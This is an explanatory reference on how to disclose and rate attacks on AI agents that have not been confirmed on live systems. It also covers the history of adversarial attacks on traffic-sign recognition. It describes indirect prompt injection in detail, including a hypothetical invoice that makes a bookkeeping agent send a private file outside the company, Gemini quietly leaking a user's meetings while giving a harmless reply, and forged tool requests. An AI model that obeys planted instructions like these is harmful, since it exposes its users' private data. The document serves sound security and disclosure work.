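# Disclosing and assessing attacks on AI agents before they are confirmed on real systems

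## What an unconfirmed attack on an AI agent is, and how disclosure normally works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside content and take actions such as sending mail or running code. Researchers keep finding ways to make such agents harm their users. They often publish an attack after only arguing that it would work, simulating it or running it on a test copy. An attack is unconfirmed until someone shows it working on a system that people use. Software security has had written rules for reporting flaws for about 25 years, but those rules are mostly based on the assumption that a product's maker can check the flaw directly.

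In an invented example, a small company uses an agent for bookkeeping. The agent opens suppliers' invoices, records the amounts and emails people when something needs an answer. It can also open the company's files. An attacker posing as a supplier hides a sentence in an invoice, telling the agent to send a private file to an outside address. A researcher builds an agent with a similar model, tools and settings, and gives it the doctored invoice twenty times. The agent sends the file in 14 of the 20 trials, but nobody has tried the invoice on a product.

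The researcher's copy is a replica. A live system is a product or service in use with its real defences switched on, and it may differ from the replica in ways the researcher cannot see. For example, the vendor might strip hidden text out of documents or ask the user before any file leaves. The 14 successes give an attack success rate of 70 per cent, which is the share of trials in which the attack reached its stated goal. The doctored invoice is a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works under stated conditions, in this case those of the replica. Confirmation comes in degrees, and this result is well above an argument on paper but short of a working attack on a live system.

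### How the invoice takes over the agent

The invoice works by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, traces the weakness to the way a language model takes its input. The user's request, the vendor's standing instructions and the invoice all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the word fragments it processes), and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. Database engineers dealt with a similar problem by passing the command and the data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

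Real products have shown the same weakness, and the position paper analyses eleven attacks on them. In one, a document or website planted instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example much like the invoice one, in which hidden instructions in a stranger's email make an email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them.

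The damage from an attack depends heavily on the agent's tools. According to the brief, three capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The bookkeeping agent has all three. If it could send mail only to approved addresses, the hidden sentence might still fool the model, but the file would not be sent to the attacker.

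Hijacking an agent is different from a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against harmful requests. The person typing a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden output, whereas the user in the invoice case is the victim and asked only for this month's accounts. Bookkeepers send files to outside addresses every day, so a safeguard that refuses dangerous requests may not block the action. The action is a problem because an attacker ordered it. More than one company may be involved, since the model's developer trained the model but somebody else may have connected it to the mailbox and the files.

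### Three disclosure policies

Anyone who finds a security flaw has to decide whom to tell. They can follow one of three broad policies, each of which depends on a guess about what attackers already know.

Secrecy is the oldest disclosure policy. In the nineteenth century, locksmiths argued over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade, and the same argument carried over to computers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *Disclosure Choices* describes the modern form of the policy. Vendors may want no disclosure to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders stay silent in the hope that attackers will never notice the flaw. People who sell or use attacks also stay silent. The policy relies on nobody else making the same discovery. CERT/CC points out that the flaws it covers are by definition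 out of public view, so it is hard to tell whether it works.

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw as early as possible, typically with working attack code. The best-known venue for it was Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993 because he was dissatisfied with the existing channels, particularly CERT/CC. Bugtraq published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded. Elias Levy, who later moderated the list, recalled that vendors at the time weren't making patches at all. Supporters of full disclosure assume that attackers may well know about a flaw already, and that vendors move faster when their customers know too. Full disclosure also helps with unconfirmed attacks, because it gives other researchers enough detail to reproduce the flaw and confirm it.

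Coordinated disclosure means first reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, then publishing it after an agreed time. In 2000, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy posted an early written policy that gave vendors five working days to reply before the finder went public. A year later, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre made the best-known case against full disclosure. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed to that year's worms, self-spreading programs such as Code Red and Nimda. All of them used flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code. Culp argued that administrators needed the patch but not the instructions for exploiting the flaw. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, replied that this was the classic dispute of "bug secrecy vs. full disclosure", with Microsoft leading the effort to restrict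 information.

Culp points out that patches had been available for as much as a year before some of the worms struck, but few people had installed them. This counts against the claim that publicity gets users to protect themselves, but it also shows that a quiet fix achieves little if people don't install it.

The coordinated approach assumes that some vendor can repair the flaw and that attackers will not find it in the meantime. Its early supporters called it "responsible disclosure". One reason "coordinated disclosure" replaced that name, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, is that the person on the other side has their own wants and interests. Limited disclosure is a middle course in which the finder announces the flaw but withholds the proof of concept.

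### An ordinary case, from report to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that overlong text crashes a program, a familiar sign that an attacker might be able to take control of it. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) uses this kind of flaw as an example. The draft set out an early model of coordinated disclosure for the IETF, which sets internet standards, but it never became a standard. Christey (2002) explained on a mailing list that many of the IETF's security advisers doubted whether the IETF should adopt "human practices" at all. Even so, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* follows its outline in much the same order.

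The researcher first checks that the flaw is real, that the crash is repeatable, and that nobody has already reported it. The researcher then sends the vendor a private report with everything an engineer needs to reproduce the crash. Many vendors run a disclosure programme, a published channel with rules for receiving reports. A programme that pays for reports is called a bug bounty. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes the report to every affected vendor and arranges the timing of disclosure.

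Christey and Wysopal gave the vendor seven days to acknowledge the report. An engineer then reproduces the crash by installing the version the researcher named and entering the same text. The engineer traces the cause, looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the product, and writes a patch, which the researcher can test. Their draft set a target of 30 days from the first notice, with extensions for a vendor acting in good faith.

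Before publication, the flaw normally gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that everyone can use to refer to it. Many vendors can assign one themselves, and a coordinator can assign one in a case it is handling. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice of which versions are affected and what users should do. The researcher publishes too, and gets credit for finding the flaw.

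The embargo is the agreed period before publication. It is commonly 90 days, a deadline Google did much to establish, but researchers often shorten it to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The deadline protects users from a vendor who would otherwise delay the repair indefinitely.

### Why the sequence needs a confirmed flaw

Unless the engineer sees that crash, nobody can trace its cause, tell whether a patch has worked, or say which versions belong in the advisory.

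Those who receive reports have built this expectation into their procedures. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* describes a report as basically an assertion that certain conditions let an adversary do something, and treats replicating the main claims as an important step in handling it. An analyst may treat a report as credible once the vendor, or someone independent of both vendor and reporter, confirms it. Without that confirmation, the analyst considers whether the report is specific about what is affected and detailed enough to reproduce. Vagueness about products or versions makes a report less credible, as do extraordinary claims backed by ordinary evidence.

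Other procedures are similar. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how analysts at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ask vendors to validate researchers' claims about previously unknown flaws. Under CERT/CC's older intake rules, *Request Guidelines*, a report with neither a proof of concept nor a proposed patch would get low priority or be refused.

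Christey and Wysopal did make some allowance for unconfirmed flaws. They noted that a flaw may be theoretical when first reported, or may appear only intermittently, and they let a vendor who could not reproduce a flaw decide whether there was still enough evidence for it. They also warned that a theoretical flaw sometimes proves easier to exploit once somebody builds a tool for it. These were side notes in a draft about ordinary software, but the same issues come up constantly with AI agents, for four reasons.

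**Results vary from run to run.** Suppose the researcher sends the invoice to a vendor whose product behaves exactly like the replica. An engineer who tries it once has a 30% chance of seeing nothing. If the product's defences cut the success rate to 10%, ten tries in a row would all fail about a third of the time. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and the Frontier Model Forum says that failures of the model and of the software that runs it as an agent are probabilistic and hard to predict. An engineer can confirm an ordinary software bug by watching the program crash, but learns rather little from trying the invoice a few times and seeing nothing.

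**The model can change without notice.** A desktop program stays at the same version until someone updates it. A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can swap the model, reword its standing instructions or tighten a filter at any time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) counts this as a strength of hosted software, because vendors can often repair it quickly for most customers. But the version a researcher attacked may be gone a month later, and an outsider cannot reinstall it. If an attempt to reproduce the attack then fails, the attack may never have worked, or the vendor may have changed something in between.

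Reporting forms make this worse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said a useful report has to give the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, since people may reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

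**One weakness can span many vendors.** A class-level flaw is a weakness that many products share because of how their technology works, and no single patch fixes it. Before agents were common, CERT/CC issued a note about one, VU#425163. It covered classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in many small steps. An attacker could alter an input so that any such classifier would mislabel it. CERT/CC then had to work out whom to notify. The researchers who devised the training method had not deployed the products, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. Christey and Wysopal had told vendors to alert others who shared their code, but two bookkeeping agents can share this weakness even if they share no code.

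The researcher with the invoice is in the same position. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI reports do not pass them on by default, so anyone who discovers a flaw affecting many systems has to report it to each developer separately. Those developers may get different results. The more parties an embargo includes, the more likely one of them is to leak.

**Often there is no patch.** Some agent flaws can be fixed. One attack in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* worked because the coding agent Claude Code could run a certain network command without asking the user, and a vendor can require approval for that command. It is harder to make a model reliably tell instructions from data. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to do this. Others dispute that prompt injection is unfixable, but the problem for embargoes doesn't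 depend on who is right. A 90-day embargo gives the vendor time to prepare a patch. If the vendor can only limit the agent's tools and lower the attack's success rate, it is unclear what the researcher is waiting for or when the embargo should end.

The researcher can therefore make two opposite mistakes. The first is to publish a false alarm. If the real products strip hidden text before the agent reads it, announcing that bookkeeping agents leak private files would make customers and engineers respond to a danger that does not exist, and people would take the researcher's next report less seriously. The second is to stay silent about a real danger, waiting for a confirmation that no vendor can give, while someone else with the same idea sends the invoice to real companies.

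CERT/CC tells its analysts to start by presuming that a report is credible, because a little extra work on a bad report is better than turning away a good one. That is sensible for an analyst handling reports in private, where believing a false one wastes a few hours, but a false report does more harm in public. Publishing a real attack that has no remedy can also do harm because, as CERT/CC warns, telling people about a problem without telling them how to fix it can give attackers the advantage.

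## Stating how far an attack has been confirmed

A researcher can lower the risk of both mistakes by stating exactly what the evidence shows. The usual terms are too vague. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses "real-world attacks" for attacks on named products such as Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin, but a hurried reader could think criminals had carried them out. "Demonstrated" is also vague, since people use it for attacks on both toy programs and products with millions of users.

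The scale below has six levels. It is this reference's own and not an official standard.

| Level of confirmation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argued only | The attack follows from how such agents work, if the argument's assumptions hold | Whether any model would obey the planted text, and whether its tools would then do the damage |
| Simulated or benchmark | A model obeys the planted text in a simplified setting, with mock tools or standard test tasks | Whether the attack still works with real tools and realistic data |
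| Replica | The whole attack works on a copy built from the same or similar parts | Whether the live system has the same settings, and which defences the vendor runs out of sight |
| Live system, on the researcher's own account | The attack got past the real defences at least once, if the account is accurate | Whether the researcher misread the result, and whether it holds for other customers |
| Reproduced by the vendor or a third party | The result does not depend on one person's honesty or set-up | How many customers are exposed, and whether attackers know of the flaw |
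| Seen in use by attackers | Somebody has the knowledge and the motive to try the attack on real targets | How often it succeeds, and who else is exposed |

A level applies to one attack on one product at one time. The invoice attack could be at the replica level for one bookkeeping product but only argued for another. Since a vendor can change a hosted agent overnight, a statement of the level needs a date and, if known, the model's version.

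The scale ranks evidence by how close it comes to harm on real systems, so a higher rank does not always mean more certainty. CERT/CC notes that in easy cases a short description or a screenshot is enough to show that a report is probably accurate. With an agent, however, a screenshot may show the only success in fifty tries. A fully logged experiment on a replica can be better evidence than a stranger's screenshot of a live product, even though it ranks lower.

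Most attacks are a chain of steps, and researchers often test only some of them. Suppose someone shows that a live agent obeys hidden text in a document, then assumes without testing that the agent could also have emailed a file to the attacker. Only the first step has been confirmed on a live system. Because the attack needs every step, its confirmation level should be that of the least-tested one.

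### The Gemini calendar flaw

The security company Miggo described an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini assistant in January 2026. According to the security news site The Hacker News, the attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then read the invitation, copied a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless reply.

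Miggo reported that all of this worked in the live product, though the last step, in which the attacker reads the summary, depended on the customer's settings. Miggo said the attacker could see the new event under many companies' calendar settings, which is a narrower claim than saying the attack stole data from Gemini users in general. A careful statement would say that the hijacking of Gemini was confirmed at the live-system level and that the theft worked only where the calendar shared new events with the attacker.

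Google dealt with the problem after Miggo reported it, which is good evidence that it took the report seriously. A statement that Google's engineers had reproduced the whole attack would be slightly stronger evidence, because vendors sometimes tighten a filter as a precaution. Without such a statement, the case belongs at the level of the researcher's own account, although Google's response strongly suggests that the next level would be accurate.

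Vendors can also accept what a researcher found but deny that it is a flaw. The same article covers a report by XM Cyber, another security company, on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. XM Cyber found that someone with minimal permissions could take over "service agents", automated accounts with much greater privileges. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". The disagreement seems to be about what the platform should allow, so another successful test would not settle it.

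### Flaws whose danger depends on the deployment

Sometimes anyone can confirm a weakness by reading the code, but it remains unclear whether an attacker can reach it. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company called Stealth, presented a group of such flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. Normally, the model requests a tool in a structured format, and the surrounding software carries out the request. According to The Hacker News (2026), the common flaw was that the software did not check that the request had come from the model. An attacker who could get a correctly formatted request to the right place could therefore run the agent's tools directly, in several cases without the model running at all.

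The three companies' products shared this weakness, but an attacker needed different access to each. The AWS flaw required a logged-in user who could send requests to the service. In Google's development kit, the attacker had to be able to insert events into an agent's session history, and could then forge a person's approval for a sensitive action. Vercel's flaws required malicious code already running inside the agent's sandbox, the isolated area where the agent runs programs. Even then, the attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed.

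AWS repaired its hosted service, but The Hacker News checked the public code for Strands, AWS's open-source code for building agents, on 5 August and found a comparable path still there. This independently confirms the weak code, but it does not show that an attack works on any particular product built with Strands. A product is exposed only if its developer lets untrusted people supply or alter the conversation history. Ingber and Ivgi said AWS told them that this was the customer's responsibility. AWS added a page to its documentation telling developers to build the history from their own application.

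"Strands is exploitable" would therefore be true of only some Strands products. A more useful report would name the condition that makes a product vulnerable, say that the code path is confirmed, and give a separate confirmation level for each tested product. If nobody has tested any, the attack on Strands products is still only argued, even if the code clearly appears to allow it.

The vendors' advisories also do not address whether anyone used the flaws against a live deployment before the fixes, and readers shouldn't take that omission as a sign that nobody did. A CVE number does not move a flaw up the scale, and official records can be wrong on details. The Hacker News found errors in both CVE entries for Vercel's flaws, and one entry named the wrong package.

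### Where researchers test agent attacks

Much of the published work on agent attacks falls below the live-system levels, and some of it describes threats that nobody has tried. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and warns against confusing the range of known threats with the range of tested ones. A threat can appear in surveys and practitioners' checklists even though nobody has systematically tried it on a working agent.

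One review examined 22 studies that ran at least one concrete attack and released something others could inspect, such as code or attack prompts. It also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of them were associated with studies already in the group, so the benchmarks add little separate evidence. Most of the attacks targeted the reasoning, memory or tools of a single agent. Researchers paid less attention to attacks that persist over time or involve several agents working together.

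The other 44 studies may still have included good experiments, because a study without public materials could not qualify for the closer look. Baek and colleagues point out that public materials don't prove much by themselves, since releasing code doesn't mean that someone else has run it and got the same result.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 274 papers on attacks, defences and the use of agents in security work. Researchers had built many benchmarks for attacks through the user's request or a tool's response, but few for attacks through messages between agents. Nearly all the research relied on GPT models, so there is less evidence about a bookkeeping product that runs on another model than the number of papers would suggest.

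Shahriar and colleagues also found that most attacks succeed with black-box access, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and watch outputs. Outsiders have roughly this access to a commercial product, so the finding makes the research more relevant to live systems. But "black-box" describes only what the attacker can see, and a researcher who runs a black-box attack on a replica with none of the vendor's defences has confirmed it only on the replica.

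### What the official scores record

The best-known official scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams. In version 3.1, an analyst first works out a base score, which reflects the flaw's lasting characteristics and assumes a reasonable worst case. The analyst can then adjust it for the state of the evidence, using this formula:

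Temporal score = base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence

The result is rounded up to one decimal place. Remediation level ranges from 0.95 with an official fix to 1.0 with no fix. The other two factors are directly relevant to unconfirmed attacks.

| Factor | Value | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code maturity | Unproven | 0.91 | No exploit code is available, or the exploit is theoretical |
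| | Proof-of-concept | 0.94 | A demonstration exists but may need substantial changes to work elsewhere |
| | Functional | 0.97 | The code works in most situations where the flaw exists |
| | High | 1.0 | The attack works every time, or automated tools already deliver it |
| Report confidence | Unknown | 0.92 | Reports suggest a flaw, but the cause is unclear and there is little confidence in them |
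| | Reasonable | 0.96 | The flaw seems reproducible, but researchers cannot fully confirm the cause |
| | Confirmed | 1.0 | Detailed reports or a working reproduction exist, or the vendor has confirmed the flaw |

Suppose an analyst gives the invented invoice attack a base score of 9.3. An attack gets that score if it arrives over a network, works reliably, and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. It must also cross a security boundary, seriously damage confidentiality, and slightly damage data integrity. No fix exists, so the remediation level stays at 1.0.

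| State of the evidence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven exploit, unknown confidence | 9.3 × 0.91 × 1.0 × 0.92 = 7.79 | 7.8 (High) |
| Proof of concept, reasonable confidence | 9.3 × 0.94 × 1.0 × 0.96 = 8.39 | 8.4 (High) |
| Functional exploit, confirmed | 9.3 × 0.97 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 9.02 | 9.1 (Critical) |

The middle row fits the researcher's replica best, because the researcher has a working demonstration but cannot look inside the real product. If the vendor reproduced the attack and found that it worked in most set-ups, the score would rise to 9.1 and the rating would change from High to Critical, which starts at 9.0.

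These adjustments are small. Setting report confidence to its lowest value, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score only from 9.3 to 8.6. An ordinary judgement about the base score can change the score more. If the analyst decides that the attack requires a user to act first, such as by asking the agent to process the invoice, the base score drops to 8.2.

In its next version, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), FIRST removed both report confidence and remediation level, noting that analysts usually set the first to "confirmed" and the second to "official fix". This makes sense for ordinary software, where most flaws have been reported, reproduced and patched by the time anyone publishes a score. For AI agents, the values that matter are the less common ones, which mark an attack as not yet confirmed or not yet officially fixed.

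Version 4.0 kept exploit code maturity, renamed it "exploit maturity" and gave it more influence on the score. It bases scores on a ranking of 270 groups of possible flaws instead of multiplying simple weights. Experts compared the groups, and FIRST ranked them with the method that chess organisations use to rate players.

The meaning of the metric changed too. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* now defines three values:

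- "Attacked" means that someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or that tools exist to make attacks easier.
- "Proof-of-concept" means that exploit code is public but nobody knows of any attacks or such tools.
- "Unreported" means that there is no known public exploit code, no known attack and no known public tool.

If an analyst has no reliable information, the calculation assumes the worst and treats the flaw as attacked.

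The new metric therefore records what attackers have and what they are doing with it, but gives little idea of whether a claim is true. If the researcher keeps the invoice code private and nobody reports an attack, the replica result counts as "unreported", the same value as an attack that someone has only argued for. Based on the facts in The Hacker News, Ingber and Ivgi's findings would also be "unreported", because they sent their exploit code to the vendors and did not release it. They would get this value even though the vendors had accepted and repaired the flaws.

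Much the same is true of the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads an analyst through a series of decisions instead of calculating a score. CERT/CC defines three exploitation states for it. "None" means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is public or the flaw has a well-known method of exploitation. "Active" requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit. CISA tells analysts to date their answer, and adds that the state does not predict future attacks or measure how hard an exploit would be to write.

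The phrase "well-known method of exploitation" can be read too broadly when applied to agents. Hiding instructions in a document is a well-known method, so an analyst could classify the invoice attack as "public PoC" before anyone had published code for it. Almost every claimed prompt injection would then qualify, including untested ones.

### Whether doubt should lower the score

There is a reasonable case for letting doubt about a flaw lower its priority. FIRST argued in version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that a flaw is more urgent when people know for certain that it exists. An engineer with ten equally serious reports and time for three should probably start with the confirmed ones.

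A single score combines how serious an attack is with how far it has been confirmed, and these call for different responses. An 8.4 could describe the unconfirmed invoice attack or a less serious flaw that the vendor has already reproduced. The vendor should repair the confirmed flaw, but the sensible next step for the invoice attack may be an afternoon of testing. The vendor cannot tell from the score which response is needed.

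The weights do not measure probability either. FIRST fitted its formula to experts' groupings of flaws by severity and accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended range. If an analyst thought the invoice attack had one chance in ten of working on a real product, the expected harm would be a tenth of what it would be if the attack were certain to work, but multiplying by 0.92 lowers the score by only 8%. The formula can also count the same doubt twice, since "unproven" and "unknown" may both result from one missing experiment. And if the score rises when a vendor confirms a flaw, a vendor can help keep it low by never replying.

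CERT/CC declines a case if the report is not credible, and considers other matters, such as how many suppliers are involved, separately, according to its *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*. This yes-or-no test does not distinguish a barely plausible claim from a nearly certain one once both have passed. That is tolerable for a coordinator that presumes reports are credible, but someone deciding whether to switch off a product needs to know how likely the claim is to be true.

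Doubt about an attack's impact does belong in the severity score. *Credibility Indicators*, a page of SSVC guidance, points out that a report can be right about a flaw and wrong about its impact. CVSS allows for this, because FIRST tells analysts to score only an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. If the researcher has shown the agent sending one harmless test file, and only supposes that it could also reach the payroll records, the analyst should leave the payroll records out of the base score. But a lower severity score is a poor way to express doubt about whether the attack works on the real product at all.

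For the invoice example, the researcher could write: "The attack has been confirmed only on a replica, where it worked in 14 of 20 trials. It has not been tried on any product. Its base score is 9.3 if a product behaves like the replica." The date and model version should follow. The level of confirmation should come before the score because people who repeat the claim are likely to shorten it, and 9.3 on its own would look like a rating of products that nobody has tested. Under version 4.0 of CVSS, FIRST requires anyone publishing a score to label it with the kinds of evidence behind it, so a score that uses only the base metrics is labeled "CVSS-B". Readers can tell from this label that the score does not account for what attackers are doing. But version 4.0 has no measure of report confidence, so the researcher still has to state the level of confirmation in words.

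## What adversarial machine learning did with attacks it had not confirmed

Long before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox, researchers were publishing attacks they had tried only on their own models. Many of them worked in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a trained model fail. In 2017, several groups disagreed over whether an attacker with a printer could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but none of them tested this on the sign-reading system of a commercially available car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the most promising attacks on four such cars, and the attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations tested.

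### The claim that a moving car was safe

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. The simplest way to make one is the fast sign method:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(∇J)

J is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient, ∇J, shows which way to change each pixel to make J rise fastest. The method keeps only the sign of each change, up or down, and changes every pixel's value by the same amount, ε. Calculating the gradient requires the model's internal details, but an image made for one model often causes errors in another.

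Kurakin and colleagues had already shown that some altered images still fooled a model after someone printed them and photographed them with a phone. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that holding a phone close to a sheet of paper is a poor test of what a car would see, because a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. They expected an altered pattern to work over only a small part of that range, so the car would read the sign correctly in most frames.

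To test this, they photographed 180 stop signs from a car window. They altered the images to fool YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture, then printed the signs on ordinary paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a repeated version of the fast sign method. From a metre and a half, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. By these figures, the attack had almost no effect at the longer distance. But YOLO also missed almost three-quarters of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the result is weak evidence about how the attack would affect a detector good enough to drive with.

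They also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on a computer in the car. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs, though it once identified one as a sports ball for only two frames.

Lu and colleagues were fairly careful in the text. They limited the claim to existing methods and asked whether somebody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. They also conceded that much of their attack on YOLO targeted parts of the program's output unrelated to the sign, which may have weakened it. In one of their own comparisons, a pattern even worked better from farther away. None of this was in the title, which said there was no need to worry.

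Other researchers objected immediately. Ian Goodfellow, a Google scientist who did much of the early work on adversarial examples, told Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector (*Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*). His frequent co-author Nicolas Papernot added that a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern to work at different angles from the start.

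### Attacks built to survive a change of view

OpenAI published such a pattern about a week after the original claim, in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). The researchers agreed that standard adversarial examples fail when the view changes, and showed one that could stop working when enlarged by just 0.2%. They then made images that kept fooling a classifier across a range of sizes and viewpoints. According to Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See*, Anish Athalye said the team had first reproduced Lu's result "in a sense", and then wondered whether a determined attacker could get round it.

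Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, explained the method in full. An ordinary attack looks for a change that fools the model in one picture. Theirs looks for a change that works on average over many random views of the same object, by maximising

average over views t of [ log P(wrong label | t(altered object)) − λ × distance between t(altered object) and t(original object) ]

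P is the probability that the model assigns to the label the attacker wants. Each t is one possible view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The distance term keeps the altered object looking like the original, and λ sets the weight of that term.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. Across 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in two, and something else in 16. The attack worked less well on a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, which the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in ten.

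The turtle was a good answer to Lu's general argument, since changes of viewpoint clearly do not protect a model from an attacker who plans for them. But Athalye and colleagues overstated the danger that Lu's group had understated, saying they had shown "conclusively that adversarial examples are a practical concern in real-world systems". They had complete access to the classifier they attacked, which was a research model and not part of a car or any other product.

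Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested an attack in conditions closer to real driving. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and shaped the stickers like graffiti so that people would ignore them. Then they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone. The classifier mislabelled the sign as intended in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A similar attack on a second classifier worked in 87.5%.

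The team had built both classifiers themselves from public data, and one could recognize only 17 types of sign. They had also cropped every frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture before running the classifier. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the attack caused the intended misreading at an average rate of 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

Later accounts of the result left out these conditions. Schneier wrote in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* that the stickers could make a car mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, but the car in the experiment only carried the phone.

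### Why the hand-cropping mattered

In October 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues followed up with a narrower objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A classifier only names what is in a picture, but a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a street scene. They ran Eykholt's images and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs.

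Lu and colleagues thought the hand-cropping explained the difference. A detector never places the box around an object quite correctly, so the pattern lands in a slightly different position each time. Careful cropping removes that variation and most of the effect of distance and angle. The crops were also only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to change.

This paper stated its limits much better. Its title includes "currently", and the text acknowledges that detectors may not be immune and claims only that nobody had yet shown an attack on one. Eykholt's group also cooperated with Lu's group by supplying full-resolution videos on request and commenting on a draft of the criticism. Lu's group could therefore test the attack without rebuilding it, which avoided the usual argument about whether a failed reproduction had used the right materials.

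About two months later, in December, three of the same researchers reported an attack that did fool Faster R-CNN and also worked on YOLO (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The attack needed large, obvious changes to the sign. All three of their patterns worked reliably when pasted into videos by computer, but when printed and stuck to a real sign, two of them fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, did better, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped. Their patterns also got past image-processing defences, such as compressing or rescaling the picture, that Guo and colleagues had found effective against earlier attacks.

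Eykholt's team also extended its method to detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A full poster hid the sign in 72.5% of frames outdoors. The team had full access to YOLO when it made these patterns.

Statements about what attackers cannot yet do go out of date quickly, but people keep citing them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarised Lu's October result as showing that the best detectors "are currently not fooled" by Eykholt's first attack. That was still true of the original stickers, but a revised version had by then fooled a detector, so a reader who remembered only that detectors are not fooled would have been a year out of date.

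### Seven years later, on cars people could buy

None of this settled whether the attacks worked on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, and claimed to be the first successful attack of its kind. Wang and colleagues surveyed attacks that hide signs or create false ones, and found only two earlier works that had tested a commercial vehicle. Each had tested a single model, and one did not name it.

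Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all best-selling brands in the United States. They chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already worked on models they were not designed for: RP2 (Eykholt's team), SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). Manufacturers do not publish their sign-reading models, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a public model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the car. The surrogate stands in for the car as a researcher's replica stands in for a live agent.

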